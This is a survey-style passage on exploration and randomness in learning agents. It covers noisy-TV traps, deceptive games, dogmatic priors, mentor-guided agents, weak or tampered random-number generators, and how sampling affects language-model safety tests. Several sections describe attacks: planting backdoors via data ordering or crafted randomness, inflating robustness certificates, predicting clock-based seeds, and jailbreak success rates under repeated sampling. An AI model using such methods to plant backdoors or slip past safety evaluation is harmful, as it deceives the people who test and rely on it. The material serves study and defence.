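The bonus fails because it mixes two sources of error: epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and goes away with learning, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment that more data can't remove. Suppose a model has to predict whether a lamp is on (1) or off (0), and starts with a guess of 0.5, so its first squared error is 0.25. If the lamp is always on, the error soon falls to zero. If a coin toss decides each time, 0.5 remains the best guess and the error stays at 0.25. The first error is the same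 in both cases, so the agent can't use it to tell which lamp it can learn to predict.

### Subtracting the noise or rewarding progress

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train the model to estimate how variable the next observation will be, as well as to predict it. The bonus is then

squared error − η × predicted variance,

where η sets how much of the variance to subtract. With η = 1, the coin-toss lamp eventually earns 0.25 − 0.25, or nothing.

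They tested this bonus on grids of four and six rooms, where one action only replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. With this noise, an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer places, while the agent with the corrected bonus explored almost as well as before. In *Super Mario* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. The corrected bonus did better than three others, including random network distillation, which gives a high bonus for observations unlike those the agent has seen before. Without the photographs, two of the three did better than it.

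They also found an unintended trap in the game *Bank Heist*, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent that received only a prediction-error bonus kept leaving and returning, and dropped dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. Its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it visited less of the maze. With the corrected bonus, the agent visited more of the maze but scored lower, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration in this game.

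Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. Its variance estimates may also be unreliable in the unfamiliar places where exploration takes the agent.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards learning progress instead. The bonus is the error the model would have made before its latest update minus the error it makes now, both on a logarithmic scale. A second network estimates the earlier error. The lamp that is always on earns a bonus while the model improves, and the coin-toss lamp earns none.

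One of their tests used Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They replaced the usual rewards with three rewards at random places and added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the percentage of the car's possible positions and speeds that agents with different bonuses covered.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
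|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus predicted variance | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but two of the other bonuses in the table did better when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement among models is also small compared with the variation of about 15 points between its five runs. The 2021 remedy lost 60 per cent of its coverage here, although noise had hardly affected it in its own grid tests. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions, another method was slightly ahead without noise, but learning progress reached the most positions with noise, covering 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when an action triggered the noise.

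Bhaskara and Wang train a separate network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and subtract that from the current error. In a small grid world, their agent learned a more accurate model faster than agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting rarely visited places. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent covered an entire 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region. But *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still describes learning features that leave out the noise as an open problem.

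Most of this work tests accidental distractors rather than ones placed by an opponent. In the experiments above, the researchers chose the noise in advance, and it did not adapt to the agent. Good results against such noise may be weak evidence of robustness to a deliberate attack, as Lobo and colleagues found for off-policy evaluation.

### Bonuses that reward the wrong thing

Some bonuses steer an agent away from the most informative action even when the agent maximises them perfectly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspection and play. Inspection shows whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. In play, the display stays on, and each button press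 makes it show a random colour and a digit that depends on the button.

The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing from watching the display. It can hear the alarm in either mode, but the alarm might still ring after any length of silence. The agent can find out in advance whether the alarm will ring only by inspection.

Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded for surprising observations always chooses play if it discounts later rewards at all, because the random colours keep earning a bonus forever. An agent with a particular bonus for rarely seen observations also chooses play if it plans at least 64 steps ahead. Better training would not help, since the proofs concern agents that already maximise their bonus. An agent rewarded for the total information it gains about which possible world is real avoids the mistake, provided it doesn't discount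 that reward, considers finitely many worlds and gives each a nonzero probability at the start.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, limit the damage a bonus can do. They point out that watching static produces large prediction errors but no information that would help the agent earn more. Their bonus is the change in a score φ that depends on everything the agent has experienced:

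bonus = γ × (φ after the step) − (φ before the step),

where γ is the discount factor. If φ never falls and has an upper limit, it eventually all but stops rising. From then on, the bonus is nearly the same whatever the agent does, so it no longer affects the agent's choices. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest total reward is then close to optimal for the task itself.

In one test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, and φ was the number of different levers the agent had tried. With a bonus based on φ, the agent tried more levers than it did without one and still settled on the lever that gave the reward. It kept switching between the right lever and the others when the bonus was for varied behaviour instead. The researchers also outline a prediction-error bonus of the safer kind, in which φ includes the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples.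 Watching static could not raise that accuracy indefinitely. The guarantee covers only the agent's eventual behaviour, so the agent could still waste a lot of time before φ levels off.

### Games built to mislead

A designer can also mislead an agent by the way they arrange genuine rewards. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) built a set of simple video games for this purpose, and their paper *Deceptive Games* describes three kinds of trap.

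- A greed trap offers an early reward that puts a larger one out of reach. In one game, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but only a player who has rescued all three can defeat the enemy, which is worth 14.

- A smoothness trap hides the best solution among many bad ones. One path leads safely to a nearby exit, and another leads past deadly enemies to a much larger reward. A program that samples a few ways of taking the second path mostly sees itself die, so it stops looking there.

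- A generality trap breaks a rule that has worked so far. Each of the first nine pieces of cheese earns a point, and the tenth kills the player.

Thirty-six game-playing programs each played 11 levels ten times. No program solved every game. Only 14 of the 360 runs of the hostage game reached the best outcome, and only 4 did so on the first level with the dangerous path. In the cheese game, 235 runs earned the full nine points, but only 48 did when the level also had an exit, apparently because most programs took the immediate win.

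Anderson and colleagues argue that more sophisticated programs rely on more assumptions about typical games, which gives a designer more to exploit. In a game that rewards players for delaying victory, the program with the best overall results succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, while a simple greedy search succeeded in 9.

All these programs knew the rules and could simulate their moves in advance, so the results show failures of planning. An agent that had to learn the rules by trial and error could also get the rules wrong. The paper mentions games that punish exploration itself, but does not test any.

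### A belief that prevents its own correction

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how a belief can stop an agent from exploring. The agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a theoretical model of general intelligence. AIXI starts with a prior that gives a weight to every environment a computer program could generate. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the results of its actions, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but because it makes no calculation errors, any bad behaviour must come from its prior.

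Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its discounted average future reward, on the same scale. Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy π and a small number ε. They then combine two descriptions of the world:

- ξ is an ordinary weighted mixture of all the environments AIXI considers.

- ν behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

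The new prior, called the dogmatic prior, gives ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2. Dividing both by their sum gives probabilities of 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that leaving π leads to hell.

Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.02 from following π. If it departs from π, ν gives it no reward. Even if ξ gave the maximum reward of 1 forever, the expected value of departing would be only 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore stays with π, although another policy might actually earn fifty times as much.

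Bayes' rule shifts probability between two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent observes. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation, so the odds of 100 to 1 in favour of ν are the same after a million steps as at the start. The agent would have to depart from π to get evidence against ν, but its belief in ν deters it from doing so. It can still learn to predict the results of its own policy very accurately, and lacks only evidence about what would happen under policies it never tries.

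The agent follows the policy π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. At ε or below, it has little to lose and may depart from π. Above ε, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a poor bandit arm or in a pointless loop. Such a prior can even make the agent predict only a third of the bits in a binary string correctly, when random guessing would get half right.

Leike and Hutter consider this prior unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural prior that would exclude it. Their abstract mentions both unlucky and adversarial choices of prior. The argument applies to Bayesian learners in general if an attacker can set the prior freely, and such an attacker would not need to falsify any rewards.

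An agent can also stop exploring with a much less extreme prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to the possibility that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never presses that button again. If the button starts giving 1 at step 101, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

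### Why an agent that tries everything is in danger

Theorists have tried to rule out such failures by requiring asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value still achievable from its current position. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with this guarantee must take fatal risks.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues replace this assumption with one they call No Heaven. They assume that the agent's value in the real environment never approaches the maximum of 1, so the agent never reaches a situation in which almost perfect rewards continue for ever.

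Under this assumption, they prove that for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either make the event happen or lose access to it. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable situation in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. The event they worry about is the agent's destruction. The proof has four steps.

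1. Take any plan, such as jumping off a cliff, and suppose that the agent tries it only a limited number of times, although it keeps coming back to the cliff.

2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the agent jumps one more time, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. A computer program could generate this environment, so the agent's guarantee covers it.

3. The agent never makes the extra jump, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same in both. In the second, it keeps passing up perfect rewards while its actual value stays clearly below 1. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must keep trying the plan without end.

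4. If each try destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1 per cent, the chance that it survives 500 tries is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. As the number of tries grows, the chance falls to zero.

Such an agent can avoid destroying itself only if it loses every recognisable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without these opportunities incapacitated, because any capable agent in the real world has the means to harm itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

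They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose performance becomes optimal only on average over time. Leike and Hutter had already warned that such an agent must sometimes explore by taking actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They noted that an agent can also satisfy the definition by walking into a trap, because no policy does better from inside the trap.

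The theorem does not show how soon disaster comes. It also depends on the guarantee covering every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the thousandth jump leads to paradise. If designers can rule out such environments in advance, the agent does not have to test for them.

### Between too little exploration and too much

An agent that explores only when it expects to gain may keep a false belief forever. Forcing it to test every belief eventually can correct this, but the agent will then also test its true beliefs about what would kill it. The agent's own data cannot settle which risk is greater. If it has never deviated from its policy, its data fit equally well whether deviating is fatal or harmless. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high, but with a dogmatic prior, that judgement can be completely wrong.

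The agent therefore has to get the missing information from somewhere else. Researchers have proposed letting it explore in a simulator, as some developers do with driving systems, or restricting it to actions that it can probably undo. Others have proposed penalising risk or having the agent ask for help in unfamiliar states.

Cohen and colleagues propose an idealised agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a human. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proofs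 assume that Mentee's initial hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy.

They tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares contained dispensers that usually gave a reward of 1, and others contained traps that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

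Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough for it to recover from its mistakes, so that by adulthood it can judge which unknown risks to avoid. A mentor can make exploration safe without understanding every danger. Human mentors may never take some fatal sequence of actions simply because it is too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to them, though they might not recognise the danger if the agent asked them to approve it. The method requires a trustworthy mentor, and it makes only exploration safe. Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting if it wrongly concluded from its limited experience that a fatal action was the best available.

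## Random numbers that can be predicted or altered

An attacker who can predict an agent's random numbers knows when it will experiment, and an attacker who can alter them can influence what it tries. A random-number generator can have any of three properties that matter here:

- Its output looks random. Statistical tests check this, for example by counting whether a stream of bits contains about as many ones as zeros.

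- Its output is unpredictable. An opponent who knows how the generator works and has seen its earlier numbers still can't work out the next ones.

- Nobody has tampered with it. The program really receives numbers from the generator its developers chose, and that generator has no hidden weakness.

A generator can produce numbers that look random but that an attacker can predict. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes one such generator, Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted for an official standard in the early 2000s. Anyone who held the secret behind its backdoor could predict its numbers. Researchers suspected the backdoor by 2005, but the security company RSA still made Dual EC the default in its encryption library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirmed that the NSA had a programme for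 secretly weakening encryption standards.

### How a seed fixes every later number

A linear congruential generator is one of the oldest and simplest kinds. It computes each number from the one before:

next number = (a × current number + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. Take a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7. The first step gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The second gives 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which leaves 1. The full sequence is

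6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7,

and then it repeats. Each number from 0 to 15 appears exactly once per cycle, so a test that only counts them finds nothing wrong.

Suppose the news site shows a random headline whenever the generator produces 0 or 1, which makes ε one eighth. The site will experiment on visitors 2, 11, 18, 27 and so on. Each number in the sequence determines the next, so someone who knows the formula can list these visitors in advance from the seed or any single number.

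An attacker who knows the random seed can defeat the robust bandit algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues, which works only if the attacker can't tell in which rounds the algorithm's slow copy will run. The attacker can use the whole corruption budget in those rounds.

### What cryptographic generators add

Practical generators have far more than 16 possible states, but most are designed to favor speed over security. The table includes the generators in PyTorch, a leading package for training neural networks, and NumPy, the usual package for numerical work in Python.

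| Generator | Example of use | Can an opponent predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential | drand48, a standard Unix function | Yes, easily |
| Mersenne Twister | PyTorch on ordinary processors | Yes, after seeing enough of its output |
| Permuted congruential (PCG) | NumPy's default | With more difficulty, but published attacks exist |
| Philox | PyTorch on graphics processors | It offers no guarantee, because its designers weakened a cipher to gain speed |
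| Cryptographic | Operating systems | No efficient method is known |

A random number generator is cryptographically secure if no efficient method can distinguish its output from true randomness. No efficient method can predict its next number either, since successful predictions would show that the output wasn't truly random. Operating systems measure unpredictable physical events, such as thermal noise and the timing of keystrokes, and use the measurements to seed a cipher or a hash function (a function that scrambles its input irreversibly). The physical events alone would supply random numbers too slowly for most purposes.

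More secure random number generators also have drawbacks. Prabhu and colleagues describe Opacus, a package for differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. Anyone who can predict the noise can subtract it. Opacus supports a cryptographic generator but leaves it off by default because it slows training. The only such generator for PyTorch hasn't been updated since 2021 and takes extra effort to use with current versions. Developers also repeat runs with the same seed to check results or find bugs, which they can't do if the generator keeps collecting fresh randomness.

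These delays matter most in training, which can use millions of random numbers. A website that needs one or two per visitor could get them from the operating system without noticeably slowing down.

### Seeds in machine-learning software

Prabhu and colleagues examined the generators and default seeds in 13 machine-learning packages. They found no common practice.

| Default seed | Packages | Weakness |
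|---|---|---|
| Randomness from the operating system | TensorFlow, NumPy, scikit-learn, PyTorch on most systems | None in the seed itself |
| A random whole number up to one billion | The version of Keras built into TensorFlow | An attacker can try every value |
| The fixed text "global_seed" | Keras | The seed is public |
| The clock | TensorFlow Federated, part of TensorFlow Privacy, PyTorch on 32-bit Windows | An attacker can estimate the time |
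| Whatever the user supplies | JAX, JAX Privacy | Security depends on the user |

A weak random number generator is insecure even with a good seed. For example, NumPy takes its seeds from a cryptographic source, but its generators are not cryptographic.

TensorFlow Federated, which lets many devices train a shared model without handing over their data, takes the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock. If the clock counts microseconds and an attacker can estimate the server's starting time to within ten seconds, only ten million seeds are possible. The attacker can try them all with a computer and use the right one to recover the noise.

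Checking the output does not expose this kind of weakness. Prabhu and colleagues tested noise from Opacus with a tool that looks for privacy violations. With known rounding problems fixed, the tool reported violations in 36 of 60 runs with a cryptographic generator and 32 of 60 with an ordinary one. They also found that none of the 13 packages tested its generator with a standard suite of statistical tests or published results from one.

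They classify attacks by target:

- An attack on the seed can reduce a model's performance, privacy or fairness.

- An attack on a package that the software depends on can also change the generator. It can plant backdoors or falsify measures of robustness, and the victim may only need to install a compromised version.

- An attack on the machine-learning framework gives the attacker the most control, because it can also change the functions that use the random numbers. It is easier to notice than the other two.

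### A tool that replaces unsafe generators

Prabhu and colleagues also built a protection tool, RNGGuard, and tried it on PyTorch. It first analyses the package's source code to find every function that depends on random numbers, then replaces the unsafe ones with safer functions while a program runs. Its static mode supplies a generator seeded by the operating system wherever the program has not specified one, and a cryptographic generator for privacy noise. Its dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on the numbers as the program uses them.

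One pass through the training data took 15 seconds without protection, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. With privacy noise, a pass took 55 seconds without protection. Static mode added 16.5 per cent to that time, and dynamic mode raised it to 571 seconds, or to 108 seconds if the tests ran in parallel with training and covered only every tenth sequence. The paper reports the overhead of dynamic mode with privacy noise as 650 per cent, but an increase from 55 to 571 seconds is about 940 per cent.

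The tool detected an attack that gave a network's initial weights the wrong distribution. But that change was crude, and dynamic mode tests only 100 numbers at a time. With so few, the test for continuous distributions gives a warning only if the share of numbers below some point is off by about 16 percentage points. Because the threshold is a 1 per cent probability of error, a sound generator should also cause a false alarm in about one test in a hundred. Static mode looks more useful in practice because it removes known weaknesses with moderate overhead and doesn't depend on recognising bad numbers.

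### Tampering with the randomness used in training

A neural network usually learns from small batches of data in random order. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), cited by Prabhu and colleagues, the attacker controls only that order. This is enough to slow down training, undo earlier progress or make the model less accurate. It can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model respond to certain inputs in a way the attacker has chosen. Other researchers have caused damage by altering a network's random initial weights, or by controlling which neurons the training software switches off, a choice normally made at random.

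Dahiya and colleagues attack the tests that certify a model as robust. Their target is randomised smoothing, which estimates how much someone would have to change an image before a classifier's answer changes. The method adds random noise to the image many times and counts how often each answer comes up. The certified radius, within which no change can alter the majority answer, is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

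Here σ is the size of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a classifier labels noisy copies of a road sign "stop" 90 per cent of the time and "yield" 10 per cent of the time. Ignoring sampling error, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. If tampered noise raises the share of "stop" to 99 per cent, the radius becomes 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16, even though the classifier is no more robust than before.

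Dahiya and colleagues first replaced the usual bell-shaped noise with noise of other shapes, which distorted the results greatly but was fairly easy to detect. They then changed one bit in every 64 inside NumPy's default generator, which made robustness look up to 81 times higher or lower than it was. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at their default settings. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want NIST to update its tests for machine learning.

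Better tests cannot catch every such attack. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for certain simple training methods in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their attack, a dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but replaces its random numbers with specially constructed ones. This creates a backdoor that lets the trainer change the model's answer to an input by altering the input slightly. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to its weights and training data. A customer who doesn't trust the trainer would therefore need some control over where the random numbers come from.

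These studies all concern training or certification. When an agent uses random numbers to choose its actions, the seed and the generator directly affect its exploration. Prabhu and colleagues' list of random steps in machine learning omits this use. For example, if an altered generator never made an epsilon-greedy site pick headline B at random, the site would learn nothing new about B. Language models also use random numbers to choose words, so the seed can affect their answers.

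The initial weights and the order of the data can affect an agent's choices only by changing what it learns from its experience. Many reinforcement learners train on past experiences picked at random from a replay buffer. Someone who controlled those picks could leave out the few records of successful exploration, so the agent would learn little from them. Programs often use the same package for choosing actions and for training, so compromising it could affect both.

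### What neural networks have learned to predict

An opponent who knows neither the seed nor the generator's constants might still find a pattern in the numbers. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences from many linear congruential generators and tested them on sequences with new values of the multiplier a and increment c. When the modulus m was the same as in training, the transformers reached 100 per cent accuracy for moduli up to 2³², or about 4 billion. The amount of earlier output they needed grew only as the fourth root of m. A larger network could also predict sequences with moduli that were not in its training data, up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

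The researchers also found that the networks did this by using repeating patterns in the numbers' lowest binary digits. In the small generator above, the numbers alternate between even and odd, and their remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 2, 1, 0, 3. In general, when m is a power of two, the lowest k binary digits repeat every 2ᵏ steps. The network looks back that many steps, copies those digits and uses the remaining pattern to work out the higher ones. Its accuracy therefore jumps each time the number of values it has been given reaches a power of two.

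Permuted congruential generators hide these patterns by shuffling and combining the digits before output. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, show that transformers can also predict small versions of these generators. The table gives their results for sequences with new constants.

| Generator | Modulus | Numbers seen first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
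| Each of several permuted types, with a separate network for each | 2¹⁶ | 128 | nearly 100% |
| The same types, with one network for all | 2¹⁶ | 512 | over 90% |
| One permuted type | 2²² | about 1,000 | over 90% |
| Linear congruential, showing only the highest binary digit | 2¹⁶ | 256 | 95% |

In the last row, the network received only a 0 or a 1 each time, so guessing would have been right half the time. This result is the most relevant to exploration, because outsiders rarely see an agent's random numbers. Someone who watches which of two headlines a site shows also gets at most one bit per visit. Prediction would be harder in practice, because a random pick can land on the leading headline and look like an ordinary choice.

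These generators are far smaller than those used in practice. Tao and Barkeshli find that a network needs about ½√m numbers to predict the permuted type they studied most closely, where m is the modulus. NumPy's default generator is a version of this type with a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the same rule held at that size, the network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers, which would take almost 300 years to collect at a billion per second. Training also became harder as m grew, and from 2²⁰ upwards it stalled unless the network had first learned a smaller generator. Even at 2²², someone who knew the constants could try all 4 million or so starting states. A guessable seed is therefore a greater danger to current software than a trained network.

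Li and Zeng (2025) report nearly perfect accuracy for a transformer that reproduces numbers from the Mersenne Twister, in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*. They measured accuracy on the training data, so the result does not show that the transformer could predict new numbers. The transformer's output also passed most of NIST's randomness tests, although an opponent can predict the generator it was imitating.

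### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, an AI model solved an old puzzle about the origin of random numbers used in encryption. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures in 2000. Each curve's equation contains a constant derived from a published 20-byte seed. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

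This worried some people because a few possible constants might make the encryption weak, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains. If the NSA knew of such a weakness, it could have tried seeds until it found one that produced a weak curve. The discovery of the backdoor in Dual EC made this suspicion more credible. Jerry Solinas of the NSA remembered making the seeds from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find a sentence that produced them.

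An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of the company's Claude model how the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves were generated. The model solved the problem in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from drand48, a linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2⁴⁸, which was initialized from the computer's clock.

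The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, wrote a separate program to check it. According to Valsorda (2026), *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the seed for P-256, one of the main curves, is the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The original program rejected candidates that did not produce a valid curve. It also skipped about half of the valid ones, and nobody has yet explained why.

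The seeds had looked random for more than 25 years, but anyone who suspected that drand48 and the clock had produced them had few starting values to try, because two years contain only about 63 million seconds. This did no harm, because the seeds were public and never needed to be unpredictable. The simple method is reassuring for people who wondered whether the NSA had chosen the seeds to weaken the curves. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable results, it had only about a billion (2³⁰) seeds to choose from. The best-known proposal for how it might have planted a weakness needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many.

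Cook warns against concluding that language models can now break encryption, since finding the seeds was mostly a matter of brute force. But an agent that uses the current time to seed its random number generator for exploration is vulnerable to the same kind of search.

### When the environment is too predictable

An environment can also be too predictable. Researchers often test agents on old Atari games, which respond to the same sequence of button presses the same way every time. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a successful sequence, without learning to react to what is on the screen.

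Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend "sticky actions" to prevent agents from succeeding by replaying memorised sequences. In each frame, the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence contains ten button changes that must each happen in an exact frame, the chance that all ten happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move. In their tests, a method that relied on memorised sequences did much worse with sticky actions.

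The random repeats also come from a random number generator. If the software restarted it from the same seed for every game, the same button presses would always have the same results again, and the agent could go back to memorising.

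## Sampling and user feedback in language models

A language model uses random numbers every time it writes an answer, so the same question can produce different answers. A safety tester who sees one answer therefore knows little about the others the model might give. The randomness also affects training, because developers often collect ratings of these answers and train the model to write more like the ones people liked.

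### How temperature changes an answer

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and the temperature controls how random each choice is. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Tomorrow will be" and gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three candidates for the next word.

| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
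| cloudy | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| windy | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

Doubling the temperature makes "windy" more than five times as likely. At temperature 0, the software always picks the word with the highest score, a method researchers call greedy decoding.

The chosen word becomes part of the text the model continues, so one unlikely word near the start can lead to a very different answer. In principle, the same prompt, temperature and seed always give the same answer.

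### Why one test can mislead

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving an unwanted answer to a particular question. A tester who asks once has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The tester needs about 300 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

The samples have to be independent. If the test program restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, it may collect the same answer 100 times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) therefore checked that its repeated answers were new samples before counting failures.

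Rare answers matter because so many people use these models. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which measures how much a single test can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 undisguised harmful requests and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 random samples. An automated judge scored every answer for harmfulness.

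| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the same result with one greedy answer each, but after 10,000 samples Llama had given harmful answers to about 10 per cent more of the requests.

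The figures for 10,000 samples may be too high, because the judge can make mistakes and a single flagged answer makes a request count as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, a request with 10,000 harmless answers would have a 63 per cent chance of counting as a failure. The judge can't have been that unreliable with every model, since it flagged fewer than a fifth of the requests for Olmo, but a lower error rate could still inflate the figures.

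*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the measured success rate can depend on the scoring method. It applied three methods to the same 100 answers to each of 50 requests. The share of requests with at least one successful harmful answer was 100 per cent by one method, 80 per cent by another and 50 per cent by the third. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

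Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed an estimate that needs fewer. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight the answers to correct for the difference, as off-policy evaluation does with logged data. If the copy gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time and the original 0.01 per cent, each harmful answer from the copy counts as about a thousandth of an answer. Five hundred samples from the copy would contain about 50 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

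They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others. Estimates for a whole set of requests were more useful because the researchers could use them to predict the average and worst results on new requests.

### Do the seed and temperature change refusals?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models on 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose answers did not all receive the same label.

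| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
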